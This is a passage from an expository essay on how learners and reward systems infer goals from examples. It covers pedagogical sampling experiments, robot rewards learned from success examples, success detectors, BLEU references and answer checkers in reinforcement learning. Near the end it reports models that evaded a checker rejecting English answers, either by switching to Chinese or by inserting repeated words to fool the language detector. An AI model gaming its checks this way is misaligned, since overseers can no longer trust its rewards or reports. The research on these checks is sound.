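Shafto and colleagues tested both teachers and learners in the rectangle game. Eighteen students saw rectangles and, for 30 of them, chose two points to help someone else infer where the rectangle was. When they chose points inside it, they placed them mostly in the corners (0.87 of the points per unit of area, against 0.13 elsewhere). Two opposite corners define a rectangle if the learner realizes they are corners. Another 26 students had never taught, but knew that a teacher had chosen the points they saw. Given two points inside the rectangle, they drew it with the points near its corners, whereas 29 students who had picked their own points did not.

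Learners who assume a teacher chose the examples therefore tend to treat the outermost ones as the limits of the concept. This works well when those examples lie at the concept's actual limits. If they come from the middle, as 10, 11 and 12 do on the broad goal, the learner infers a concept that is far too narrow.

A second experiment created this mismatch on purpose. Shafto and colleagues made 27 cards, each showing a line, with most of the lines close to the average of 14.5 millimeters and fewer that were much shorter or longer. They asked 28 students to choose three cards to teach someone about the lengths. Nearly half chose a short, a medium and a long line, which three blind picks would produce only about 18 percent of the time. (The instructions asked for cards that would teach "the distribution of line lengths", which probably encouraged people to spread their choices. A request for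 three good examples might not have done so.)

Next, 84 other people saw three cards and rated how likely various new lines were to belong to the same category. Some saw cards that a teacher had chosen, and others saw random ones, which tended to lie closer to the average. Within each group, Shafto and colleagues told some people that the cards came from a teacher and others that they were random. People generalized most narrowly when they saw random cards but believed a teacher had chosen them, and most broadly when they saw a teacher's cards but believed they were random.

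The people who generalized most narrowly were in much the same position as a system that receives five conventional toasts. Their examples were clustered because nobody had tried to cover the range, but they thought the clustering was meant to show the range. The experiment also shows that this false belief itself led to narrower generalization, since people who saw random cards and knew it generalized more broadly.

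Studies with children suggest that teaching can narrow what learners look for as well as what they accept. Shafto and colleagues cite an experiment in which preschoolers explored a toy less after a knowledgeable teacher demonstrated it than after someone ignorant of the toy presented the same evidence. The children seem to have inferred that a teacher would have shown them anything else worth finding. *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration* found a more limited effect with a toy that could do four things. Instruction reduced what children discovered only when it came with a demonstration. An example offered as a lesson may therefore be what discourages the search for alternatives.

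### Goals with two unlike solutions

A learner can be wrong about the shape of a concept as well as about sampling. In *Distributional Expectations and the Induction of Category Structure* (Flannagan, Fried and Holyoak, 1986), people learned to recognize the work of an imaginary painter whose pictures consisted of colored rectangles with three adjustable sizes. For some participants, the painter usually stayed close to one favored size on each dimension. For others, the painter used mostly very small and very large sizes and rarely medium ones, so the pictures fell into eight clusters.

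People who saw 20 pictures by the one-cluster painter learned the style roughly correctly. People who saw 20 by the other painter got it backwards, accepting pictures with medium sizes more readily than pictures with the extreme sizes they had seen. Another group had no clear preference after 150 pictures. Eight more people saw 600 pictures over four days and learned the true pattern.

Flannagan and colleagues concluded that people first expect a single cluster and give up that expectation only after seeing enough evidence against it. They also considered another explanation, that people remember each size only roughly, so their memories of small and large sizes overlap in the middle. To help distinguish between these explanations, they had people learn two categories that looked quite different, one after the other. People who had first learned a category with several clusters, or even a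 lopsided one, did much better with the eight clusters than those who had first learned an ordinary category. This fits a change in expectation better than sharper memory, but Flannagan and colleagues did not consider the question settled, and some groups had only four people.

This matters for any goal that has two unlike solutions. Suppose a host wants either a short toast of 1 to 4 sentences or a speech of 17 to 20, and finds anything in between awkward. The host supplies examples of 2, 3, 18 and 19 sentences, which represent the goal fairly. A learner that fits a single cluster will center it on 10 or 11 sentences and rate toasts of that length above the examples themselves. Tenenbaum's learner would make a similar mistake. It is limited to unbroken ranges, and every unbroken range that includes 2 and 19 also includes 10, so it would give a 10-sentence toast a 100 percent probability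 of fitting the goal.

Here the prototype is something nobody showed, and it doesn't satisfy the goal. Asking people for more varied examples won't prevent this error, because a learner that can represent only one cluster will just widen it to fit them. The learner needs to be able to consider two clusters. People who learn about toasts presumably can, because they already know that some toasts are sincere and others comic, whereas the painter's rectangles were chosen to be unfamiliar and meaningless. The participants who had already encountered one odd category were quicker to accept another, which suggests that even a little relevant experience helps.

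### Whether a robot should assume that people are teaching it

The same choice between assumptions arises in machine learning. A common way to teach a robot is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the robot watches someone act and infers the reward that person is pursuing. *Showing versus Doing* points out that such methods typically assume the person is simply doing the task well, though someone who knows a robot is watching may act differently. For example, a cook showing a beginner how to prepare chicken might make a point of washing their hands in full view.

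In one experiment, people walked across a grid to one of three possible goals. People who were showing a partner where the goal was were more likely than those just doing the task to take a route that ruled out the other two, even though arriving at the goal would have revealed it. In another experiment, with colored tiles, a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm recovered the true rewards more accurately from people who were showing than from people who were just doing the task. The algorithm did not account for teaching, so informative examples can help even a learner that doesn't treat them as deliberately informative. The people who were showing also won about as many points as the others.

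In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) argue that building robots that expect to be taught is risky. Their example is a robot that knows it may walk on the pavement and must learn whether it may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a person who is merely walking somewhere takes each route equally often, while a person who is teaching always takes the grass. The robot sees someone take the pavement. If it started out undecided and assumes that the person is just walking, its probability that grass is forbidden rises to two thirds. If it assumes that the person is teaching, it concludes that grass is certainly forbidden. The pavement is the typical example here, and the robot rules out the grass, a valid but unusual alternative, because nobody demonstrated it.

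Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds generally. Call the person who just does the task H₀ and the one who teaches H₁. Call the robot that expects the former R₀ and the one that expects the latter R₁. If U is how well a pair does together, then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The first inequality holds because R₁ is the best response to a teacher. The second holds because a teacher, by definition, does at least as well with R₀ as a non-teacher does. The third holds because R₀ is the best response to a non-teacher. So treating a non-teacher as a teacher is never better than the opposite mistake, and can be much worse.

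When Milli and Dragan tested both robots on the demonstrations from the colored-tile experiment, R₀ did at least as well as R₁ with people who were trying to teach, even though R₁ is the better robot for such people in the proof. R₀ also did significantly better with them than R₁ did with people who were not trying to teach. Part of the reason is that some people who were supposed to be teaching did not fit the teaching model well. It was the better description of only 70.0 percent of them, while the simpler model was the better description of 89.7 percent of those who were just doing the task. But when Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixed population, R₁'s accuracy fell only to 90 percent, which would still have left it ahead of R₀, so real teachers must depart from the model in other ways too.

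Milli and Dragan gave R₁ a model that mixed the two kinds of behavior. This model fitted the demonstrations far better, but the robot's inferences didn't improve. They prove that a model can be better at predicting what people do and yet worse for inferring what they want. Most of a person's actions may be easy to interpret under either of two models, so only a few ambiguous actions matter for the inference. A model can predict the other actions well and still misjudge those few.

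Ouyang and Frank (2017), in *Pedagogical learning*, got a more encouraging result. They asked people to teach rules about strings of characters, such as "exactly five digits", and analyzed the examples that 39 of them gave. These teachers often gave a valid string followed by a slightly altered invalid one, such as 12345 and then 1234. A learner that expected a helpful teacher identified the rules at least as well as one that didn't, and generally better. In one setting, it gave the right rule a probability of 0.8, compared with 0.25 for the other learner.

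Two features of this test favored the learner that expected teaching. It chose among only three candidate rules at a time, and Ouyang and Frank built its expectations from sets of examples that real people had given. The teachers also supplied invalid strings close to the boundary, unlike someone who writes five sample toasts. The learner's advantage disappeared at k = 1, the value Shafto and colleagues used. So expecting a teacher can help when a designer knows how people teach in that particular setting, but designers rarely know this for a new kind of request.

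The cautious choice, R₀, doesn't remove the problem. Someone who offers toasts of 10, 11 and 12 sentences out of habit is neither teaching nor drawing at random, but a learner that assumes random draws still becomes 98.5 percent sure of the narrow goal. The learner would do better to ask whether a 17-sentence toast would be acceptable. Because it picked that length itself, it can interpret the answer without a theory of how people choose examples, and either answer shows which of the two goals is right.

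## Robot rewards learned from examples of success

Engineers who specify a task by examples typically give the robot pictures of the finished task and let it practice, without anyone checking which attempts met the goal. The robot therefore seldom gets feedback on whether an unusual result is acceptable. It also has no examples of failure, so the classic methods treat its own attempts as failures. As a result, the reward depends on how often each kind of success appears among the examples, even if the person who supplied them chose fairly.

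### From pictures to a reward

A typical method of this kind is VICE, from *Variational Inverse Control with Events* by Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018). The person supplies only states in which the task is done, such as camera images of a cylinder at its target, and doesn't have to show how to get there. The robot starts with untrained behavior and makes some attempts. A classifier then learns to tell the person's examples from the states the robot has just reached. Its output D, between 0 and 1, estimates the probability that a state came from the examples. The robot's reward for reaching a state is

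log D − log(1 − D),

which is zero at D = ½, positive above it and negative below. The robot adjusts its behavior to earn more reward and makes new attempts, the classifier trains again with these as the failures, and the cycle repeats.

The repetition matters because a robot can learn to reach states that fool a fixed classifier. VICE soon adds such states to its examples of failure. Fu and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-legged "ant" that had to crawl to a point 3 meters away. With VICE, the ant ended an average of about 0.6 meters from the target. With a classifier trained once, on examples and random behavior, it ended 2.7 or 3.9 meters away, depending on the version of the objective. VICE also did better than a reward based on the true success signal (1.0 or 1.6 meters), apparently because the learned reward guided the ant before it reached the target.

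The ant, maze and pushing tasks each had a single target location, so these experiments couldn't show what happens when a task has two quite different solutions.

### Two shelves

Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, describe a case with two solutions. A person collecting examples for a cleaning robot usually puts things away on a shelf at eye level, while the robot more often reaches a shelf near the ground. Suppose that either shelf is fine, and that the robot currently uses each one half the time. An ideal classifier then gives each outcome

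D = p / (p + q),

where p is the outcome's share of the examples and q is its share of the robot's attempts.

If 99 percent of the examples show the high shelf, D is 0.99 / 1.49 = 0.66 for the high shelf and 0.01 / 0.51 = 0.02 for the low one. The low shelf therefore scores almost as badly as a cup left on the floor, which would get 0 because no example shows it.

A 99–1 split might mean that the person picked typical examples, but even a fair record of their successes can give a valid outcome a negative reward. Suppose the person photographed every cup they put away for a month, and 80 percent went on the high shelf. D is then 0.62 for the high shelf and 0.29 for the low one, so the low shelf gets a negative reward. (A fair record of one person's habits is still not the random draw that strong sampling assumes.) In this setup the reward equals log(p/q), so it measures how common an outcome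 is among the examples compared with the robot's attempts. Validity affects the reward only because the examples contain no invalid outcomes.

The scores change as the robot learns. Once it uses the high shelf 80 percent of the time, p equals q for both shelves, D is ½ everywhere, and the robot has nothing more to gain. Fu and colleagues intend this result, stating that they aim to train a model whose samples "match the data". Other kinds of adversarial imitation, in which a classifier and a robot train against each other, end the same way. Xu and Denil (2019) write in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* that the process reaches equilibrium when the classifier can no longer distinguish the robot's behavior from the expert's.

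The robot therefore converges to the frequencies in the examples, so the low shelf ranks lower at the start but isn't eliminated. If 1 percent of the examples show the low shelf and the robot uses it only 0.1 percent of the time, D for the low shelf is 0.01 / 0.011 = 0.91, and the reward leads the robot to use it more often.

This protection lasts only as long as the classifier keeps training. If engineers saved the classifier from the first round and trained the robot against it, the classifier would keep rewarding the robot for moving to the high shelf. With the drift penalty from the first section set at β = 0.1, the low shelf's share would fall to about one in a million, even with the fair 80–20 examples.

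Eysenbach and colleagues show why examples alone can't settle which outcomes are successes. By Bayes' rule,

P(success | outcome) = P(outcome | success) × P(success) / P(outcome),

where every probability refers to the person who supplied the examples. The examples reveal only P(outcome | success). If the person used the high shelf 80 percent of the time and succeeded every time, P(outcome) is also 80 percent, the two cancel, and both shelves come out as equally successful. But a robot that doesn't know how often the person tried each shelf has to assume something. Eysenbach and colleagues observe that earlier methods, without stating it, assumed the person visited states as often as the robot's data does. With the robot's 50–50 split in the denominator, the high shelf looks four times as likely to count as a success.

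They also consider a more cautious robot, which plans for the worst case over everything the person might have tried. They prove that this robot should make its distribution of outcomes as close as possible to that of the examples, as measured by the squared Hellinger distance. So the cautious robot does use both shelves, but it still uses the high one 80 percent of the time. This would suit someone who wants the robot to share their habits, but it does little for someone who doesn't care which shelf it uses.

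Their experiments give more reason to think that a learned idea of success can extend beyond its examples. In one, a simulated robot learned to reach for an object whose shape and size changed from one episode to the next, even though it could never reproduce an earlier example exactly. A new size is a smaller departure from the examples than a different shelf, but the result shows that a robot can learn from examples without copying them exactly.

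### When a robot's successes count as failures

Treating the robot's attempts as failures causes a second problem, which would remain even if the examples showed both shelves equally. As the robot improves, more of its attempts succeed, so the classifier is trained to label more successes as failures. In theory its scores settle at ½, but a flexible classifier can keep separating the examples from the attempts by features unrelated to the task, such as the lighting.

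Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, measured how much treating an agent's successful attempts as failures hurts its performance. They used BabyAI, a simple grid world where an agent follows written instructions, and compared ordinary adversarial imitation with a version that used the true success signal only to remove successful attempts from the examples of failure. When the task was to go to a named object, the ordinary method succeeded 52.3 percent of the time with about 2,000 demonstrations and 86.6 percent with about 16,000. Removing the successes raised both figures to 99.5 percent. On a harder task, placing one object next to another, it raised success from 26.9 to 66.7 percent with the smallest set of demonstrations.

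Mislabeled successes were therefore a major cause of the poor results. But these figures measure only the agent's final performance, so they don't show whether the classifier penalized unusual successes more than ordinary ones.

Xu and Denil trained a simulated arm to lift a banana-shaped object and, during training, tested the reward classifier on expert successes it had not seen. The ordinary classifier kept accepting the demonstrations it had trained on but accepted fewer and fewer of the new ones. The same expert policy had produced both sets, so the rejected successes were presumably as typical as the accepted ones. This classifier had become narrower than one with a prototype bias, which would still accept new typical examples. An experimenter who tested it only on unusual successes could easily mistake this overfitting for prototype bias.

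### Treating attempts as unlabeled

Xu and Denil's remedy is to stop calling the attempts failures. In positive-unlabeled learning, a classifier learns from some known successes and a pool of unlabeled cases, each of which may be a success or a failure. Let η be the share of attempts that succeed. Then

(1 − η) × (average loss on failures) = (average loss on all attempts) − η × (average loss on successes),

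where "loss" is the classifier's penalty for treating an outcome as a success. Suppose 50 of 100 attempts succeeded. The method adds up the penalties for all 100, then subtracts the penalties for 50 successes, which it estimates from the person's examples. What remains is the penalty for the failures, although nobody has identified a single one.

With this change, the classifier in the lifting task accepted all the new expert successes throughout training, and the arm came close to the expert's performance. Xu and Denil found by trial that the method worked best with η at 0.5. Lower values tended to make the classifier label everything a failure, and higher ones tended to make it label everything a success. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) also uses 0.5 throughout. Xu and Denil acknowledge that no fixed value can be right for the whole of training, since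 the share of successes should rise as the robot improves. They also point out that η pushes the classifier to accept a certain proportion of attempts but doesn't determine which ones.

The examples have to do that, and the subtraction works only if they are a random sample of the successes in the pool. Suppose the robot leaves the cup on the high shelf in a quarter of its attempts, on the low shelf in another quarter, and on the floor in half, so η is ½. The score that minimizes the loss is ηp/q, capped at 1.

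| Examples (high–low) | High shelf | Low shelf | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 80–20 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 99–1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0 |

Balanced examples give exactly the right scores. But if the person mostly supplies typical successes, the method treats the shortage of low-shelf examples as evidence that most low-shelf attempts failed. The fair record of the person's month also gives wrong scores, because it is a random sample of the person's successes, while the pool contains the robot's successes.

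### Correcting for which successes people label

In *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018), Bekker, Robberechts and Davis argue that real labels are rarely a random sample. People may label the cases that are easier to obtain or "more obviously positive". For example, a medical record lists a disease only if the patient saw a doctor, which depends on how severe the symptoms were and the patient's social and economic position.

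They propose to model the labeling itself. Let e be the probability that someone labels a given success, which may differ from one kind of success to another, and let c be its average over all successes. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) gives the resulting distortion:

share of labeled successes = share of all successes × e / c.

Suppose there are 100 successes on each shelf, and the person labels 99 of those on the high shelf and 1 on the low shelf. Then e is 0.99 for the high shelf and 0.01 for the low shelf, and c is 0.5. The high shelf has 50 percent of all successes but 99 percent of the labeled ones.

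To reverse this, Bekker and colleagues count each labeled success as 1/e successes. The 99 high-shelf examples then count as 100 successes, and so does the single low-shelf example. The other 99 low-shelf successes are still in the unlabeled pool and counted as failures, so the method also subtracts 99 failures for the one labeled example. Bekker and colleagues prove that this estimates the classifier's error correctly on average if e is known.

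Weighting corrects the bias only on average, and a single photograph now stands for a hundred successes. If each of a hundred low-shelf successes has a 1 percent chance of being labeled, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them is, and weighting can't correct for a missing example. It also can't correct for the absence of the weather-forecast toast if nobody would ever think of offering it.

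Knowing e is harder still. When a cup on the low shelf has no label, either the attempt failed or people rarely label that kind of success, and the data may fit both explanations equally well. Bekker and colleagues therefore require the chance of being labeled to depend on fewer features than success does. Suppose the person's choice of photographs depends only on the height of the shelf, while success also depends on whether the cup is upright. The learner can then sort the attempts by height, and within each height the labeled cups are a random sample of the successes. (Even then it needs a further assumption to work out what share of the successes has labels.)

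This requirement is hard to meet when people label typical successes, because typicality depends on shared features, and a learner has to infer what counts as a success largely from those same features.

Bekker and colleagues tested a method that estimates e and the classifier together. On eight datasets, covering subjects such as newsgroup posts, mushrooms and hospital patients, it did significantly better than two methods that assume random labeling. But they had created the bias by adding artificial yes-or-no attributes that determined which successes got labels, so the requirement held by design. The chance of a label also never fell below 0.2, whereas for the low shelf it was 0.01. *PUe* (2026), which builds on this approach, warns that the bias can become large when a wrong estimate of e is close to zero, and estimates for atypical successes are likely to be that low.

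On these datasets, treating every unlabeled case as a failure sometimes worked better than the simpler remedy of assuming random labeling. Bekker and colleagues explain that a method that assumes random labeling may accept about the right number of cases but choose the wrong ones, so it both accepts failures and rejects successes.

A designer could control e instead of estimating it. If a program picks some of the robot's attempts at random and a person judges each one, every success has the same known chance of getting a label, however unusual it is. This takes more of the person's time than collecting photographs, and the person still has to recognize a low-shelf success as a success.

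### Success detectors in 2025 and 2026

Many recent systems use a vision-language model to judge, from the instruction and a recording, whether the robot succeeded. Such a model is trained on far more than one person's examples, so it may already recognize that cups can go on low shelves.

Some developers train these models further on robot recordings. *RoboReward* (2026) starts from a large collection of mostly successful recordings and creates failures by pairing a successful video with a different instruction or cutting it off before the task is done. Żołna and colleagues had used much the same two methods in their grid world, where their agent then succeeded at least 96.5 percent of the time on three tasks, even with the smallest sets of demonstrations. When used as a reward for real robots, the larger of the two RoboReward models improved learning more than an existing Google model did,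 but less than rewards from people.

When failures are made this way, an unusual success no longer counts as a failure just because it came from the robot, which removes one source of the penalty. But the successes still come from existing recordings, and if nearly all of them show the high shelf, a model could learn to expect that shelf.

Published scores make it hard to tell whether this happens. *TOPReward* (2026) uses a vision-language model with no reward training. On 150 successful and 129 failed attempts, its ROC-AUC was 0.965, compared with 0.930 for a trained reward model from *Robometer* (2026). ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores above a randomly chosen failure. A detector that placed five of the 150 successes below every failure and ranked everything else perfectly would score 0.967. If those five were the only low-shelf successes in the test, the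 detector would reject all of them despite its high score.

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys roughly 150 such verifiers and finds three measures used to evaluate them: agreement with human labels, the performance of robots trained with them, and their behavior when a robot exploits them. A verifier that always rejected one uncommon kind of success could do well on all three if the tests rarely included that kind.

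*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) is the broadest test so far, though it doesn't separate common from uncommon successes. It ran 13 detectors on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. Each detector was scored by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, so guessing gives 0.50. The best, Google's Gemini 3 Flash from 2025, reached 0.77. None got above 0.60 on assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether two small parts are touching.

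Two of the five detectors built for robot failures answered "failure" almost regardless of the input, so they rejected typical and atypical successes alike. The general-purpose models were more accurate, and when Navasardyan and colleagues read the reasoning of one of them, they found that it tended to answer "success" when the evidence was unclear. That is the opposite of what prototype bias would produce. All five specialized detectors also did worse than the general models they were trained from. Training on a narrow set of recordings may have reduced the range of cases they could judge well, but the study doesn't establish this, and prototype bias would be only one possible form of that narrowing.

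### Valid successes that got no credit

No published experiment seems to have measured how often a robot reward learned from examples rejects valid outcomes because they are atypical. The closest measurement is of hand-written checkers, the programs that decide whether a simulated robot has completed its task. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited the checkers in three widely used benchmarks. Developers often test a checker on a scripted expert, which shows that it accepts one way of doing the task.

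Song and colleagues had a language model compare each task's instruction with the checker's code, propose situations where the two might conflict, and build them in the simulator. A second model then judged from images whether the robot had carried out the instruction. The audit covered 142 tasks and found 61 defects. In 40 of them the checker accepted an incomplete attempt, and in the other 21 it rejected a valid one. Two human annotators confirmed every defect.

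Many of the valid attempts failed because of requirements that the instruction never stated. In one task, the instruction was to pick up two bottles, but the checker also required them to be at the center of the table. Another checker rejected a stapler that was on its mat but turned by 5 degrees. Like the anecdote in the five sample toasts, these extra requirements may be features of the usual solution without being part of the goal. But Song and colleagues didn't investigate how they got into the code, and a designer may have wanted the stapler straight and forgotten to say so in the instruction.

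Repairing the checkers raised some measured success rates and lowered others. On the RoboDojo benchmark, the success rate of a robot policy called VPP rose from 30.0 to 39.1 percent, so the original checkers had rejected nearly a quarter of its valid successes. On another benchmark, RoboTwin 2.0, all five policies scored lower overall, because the original checkers had accepted more incomplete attempts than they had rejected valid ones. The average could also hide a large error on a single task. The original checker gave a policy called Evo-1 no credit for placing the stapler, although the policy succeeded in most attempts. Song and colleagues have released their counterexamples, and running learned detectors on the 21 kinds of rejected success would be a simple first step toward the missing experiment.

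The harm such rejections do to a working robot depends on whether they are consistent. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) describes robots that carry out a series of commands, moving on to the next when a detector reports success. The experimenters made the detector wrong at random 10, 30 or 50 percent of the time. False reports of success did severe harm at the higher rates, while false reports of failure did only moderate harm. But the errors were independent, so a robot that had finished its task would probably pass one of the next few checks. Even at the 50 percent rate, it would fail four checks in a row only about 6 percent of the time. A detector with a prototype bias would make the same error at every check, and the robot could keep trying to put away a cup that was already on the low shelf.

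## Reference answers that mark valid alternatives wrong

A reference answer is a sample answer that a program scores other answers against, so it specifies a goal by a single example. Several examples can show more than one way to meet the goal, such as putting cups on either of two shelves, but a single reference shows only one. Whether the program accepts any other answer depends on how it compares that answer with the reference. A program that counts shared words will mark down a correct answer that is worded differently, while one that recognizes equal meanings may need only one reference.

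### Counting shared words

This problem appeared early in machine translation, because good translators rarely choose the same words. BLEU, a score that dates from 2002, calculates the share of a translation's word sequences that also appear in a human reference, separately for sequences of one, two, three and four consecutive words. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the result if the translation is too short.

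Suppose the German sentence is "Die Gäste erhoben ihre Gläser auf das Brautpaar" and the reference is "the guests raised their glasses to the bride and groom". One system translates it freely but correctly as "everyone there drank a toast to the bride and groom". Another translates it as "the guests raised their voices to the bride and groom", which wrongly says that the guests shouted at the couple.

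| Runs that match the reference | Correct paraphrase | Mistranslation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 2 words | 4 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| 3 words | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| 4 words | 2 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| BLEU | 0.39 | 0.66 |

If the paraphrase ended in "the newlyweds", no run of three words would match and the paraphrase would score zero. Researchers pool the counts over the test set, so one zero has little effect. If all systems paraphrased equally often, they would all lose about the same amount, but the ranking goes wrong when a good system paraphrases more than the others.

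### Paraphrasing the reference

Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, argued that scoring against reference translations penalizes valid alternatives in practice. Human translators tend to follow the word order and vocabulary of the source, a style linguists call translationese. If a system writes more natural German than the translators, its output will share fewer runs of words with the references.

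To test this, Freitag and colleagues used the 22 systems from a 2019 English-to-German competition, for which human ratings already existed. They hired professional linguists to translate the 1,997 test sentences again, and had other linguists paraphrase both the original references and the new ones. In a trial with 100 sentences the linguists changed very little, so Freitag and colleagues told them to paraphrase "as much as possible", with synonyms and different sentence structures. (The teachers of virtual robots also needed explicit advice before they varied their examples.)

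They then compared BLEU's ranking of the systems with the human ranking, using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Paraphrasing the original references raised τ from 0.72 to 0.79, which reduced the number of pairs in the wrong order from roughly 32 to 24 out of 231. Paraphrasing the new translations made almost no difference (0.76 to 0.77). On the previous year's competition, the gain from paraphrasing was much larger, from 0.75 to 0.91. Yet raters scored the paraphrases of the original references lower for accuracy than the originals, at 81.8 out of 100 against 85.3.

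The clearest result came from three systems that Freitag and colleagues picked because BLEU was known to score them inaccurately. One was trained only on pairs of English and German sentences. The other two also used extra German text, either to create more training pairs by translating it into English (back-translation) or to correct the system's output afterwards. These two produced more natural German.

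| Scores out of 100 | Sentence pairs only | With correction | With back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 84.5 | 86.1 | 87.8 |
| BLEU, original reference | 39.4 | 34.6 | 37.9 |
| BLEU, paraphrased reference | 12.5 | 12.7 | 12.9 |

BLEU ranks the worst system first when it uses the original reference. The paraphrased reference gives the right order, but the margins are small and the comparison covers only three systems.

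This comes close to a prototype bias, although the translations that lost points were closer to typical German and were unusual only compared with other translations. Whether a valid answer counts as unusual depends on the comparison, and here all the references were translations.

A paraphrased reference is still a single example, and few translations resemble it. The best systems scored about 15 against it, compared with about 44 against the original. Paraphrasing seems to help because translations no longer score higher for using the common style. For the winning system, the four-token sequence that most often matched the original references was ", he said.", with 28 matches. The sequences that matched the paraphrases were more often like "7.5 magnitude earthquake", which a translation should contain whatever its style.

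### Correct answers in the wrong form

Mathematics seems safer because 1/2 and 0.5 are equal even though they look different. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model works on problems with known answers, and a program compares each final answer with the reference. The model receives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If the program recognized every equivalent answer, it wouldn't matter how typical the reference was.

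Commonly used rule-based checkers often reject correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular ones on answers from an open reasoning model, with GPT-4o judging which answers were correct. The checkers almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected about 14 percent of the correct ones, and 22 percent on one of the harder sets of problems. They did well when an answer closely followed the reference's format but struggled with rarer forms. For example, such a checker may fail to match 180 minutes with 3 hours.

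Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, examined 226,000 answers that a widely used checker had marked wrong. Two language models agreed that 87,000 of them, or 38.5 percent, were right, and a manual review of 200 of these found one mistake. (The 38.5 percent is a share of the rejected answers, not of all answers as the abstract states, so it isn't comparable with the 14 percent.) The most common cause of the wrong rejections was ordinary language in either the answer or the reference, followed by formatting, such as a missing space, and notation, such as an interval where the reference had an inequality.

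A checker may give a correct answer a reward of 0 because the answer is unusual or because of a formatting difference, such as a missing space. The tests in *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) make it possible to tell these causes apart. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their value and tested them on four checker configurations, which accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent. For one configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93 percent of the failures. It accepted every unreduced fraction in the test, such as 12/36 for 1/3, but rejected 37 percent of the answers whose spacing or punctuation had changed, sometimes because of a full stop at the end. Rejecting an answer for a full stop is a programming error, since the full stop doesn't make the answer atypical in any interesting sense.

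Another configuration, which cleans up the text of both answers and compares them, had nearly the opposite pattern of rejections. It rejected only 4.4 percent of the changes in spacing and punctuation, but 25 percent of the swaps between fractions and decimals and 35 percent of the rewritten square roots. This looks more like a penalty for unusual form. Establishing a prototype bias, though, would require showing that it rejects rarer forms more often, and Xin did not measure how often models use each form.

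Huang and colleagues found that the checkers rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which they attributed to the complex problems that only those models can solve. A long expression has more equivalent forms than a whole number, so a checker may reject a correct answer even if it is written in an ordinary way. The reference itself can also be wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that this is true of 11 percent of the solutions in HumanEval, a well-known set of programming problems.

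### What false rejections do to training

A common training method has the model answer each question several times and compares the answers with one another. Each answer's advantage, which determines whether training makes it more or less likely, is

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose two of eight answers are correct, one written as 1/2 and the other as 0.5, and the reference is 1/2. An accurate checker gives both correct answers an advantage of 1.73. A checker that rejects 0.5 gives the 1/2 answer 2.65 and the 0.5 answer −0.38, the same as each of the six wrong answers, so training pushes the model away from a correct answer. If both correct answers had been written as 0.5, this checker would give all eight answers a reward of zero, and the model would learn nothing from the question.

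Early in training, the rule-based checker used by Xu and colleagues marked all eight of the model's attempts wrong on half the questions. When language models rechecked the attempts, that share fell to 35 percent. Xu and colleagues then trained a small language model, TinyV, to recheck the answers that the rule-based checker rejected. A model with 7 billion parameters averaged 54.5 percent on four mathematics tests when trained with TinyV added, compared with 51.8 percent when trained with the rule-based checker alone.

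Nearly all of this gain came from one test, a set of 250 problems the researchers assembled because their answers are hard to check. Scores on it rose from 58.6 to 68.7 percent, while scores on the other three tests moved up or down by about a point. The training questions were also ones that had already produced false rejections. With a more ordinary training set, Huang and colleagues gained 2.3 points by adding a language model as a second checker.

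Other evidence suggests that false rejections mostly slow training down. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on arithmetic with a checker that rejected every correct answer containing a certain formatting mark. The models stopped using the mark, then learned arithmetic, and ended about as accurate as models trained with a perfect checker. When a harsher checker rejected all answers in English, one model switched to Chinese, and the other inserted repeated words that made the language detector misclassify its answers.

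These results are compatible with the lasting gain from TinyV if some correct answers have no accepted form that the model can easily find. A model can easily drop a formatting mark from an arithmetic answer, but it may not be able to guess the reference's wording when the answer has to contain words. Egashira and colleagues themselves note that the model would have nothing to learn from in a domain where the checker rejected every answer.

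In their experiment, the models also stopped producing a valid form after it was consistently rejected, while accuracy recovered. That form, a formatting mark, was the most common one under normal training, so consistent rejection can evidently eliminate even the most typical answer. This hardly matters for arithmetic, because the user gets the same number either way. But someone who wanted a choice of toasts would lose variety, which an accuracy score doesn't measure.

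### Tests written around one fix

Running code is a better test than comparing it with a reference, but some developers still train models on similarity. *SWE-RL* (2025) rewards a model, on a scale from 0 to 1, for how closely the text of its code change matches the human one. When it tried rewarding only exact matches, the average reward stayed near zero throughout training, which means the model almost never reproduced the human change. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) got better repairs when a language model judged similarity of meaning than when a program compared the text. Rewarding similar text has the same weakness as BLEU, because a correct repair may look nothing like the reference and a faulty one may differ from it by a single character.

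Most coding benchmarks run the model's code. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from open-source projects. A model reads a bug report and changes the code, and then hidden tests check whether the change works. But these tests come from the human programmer who fixed the bug, and they may check details of that particular fix.

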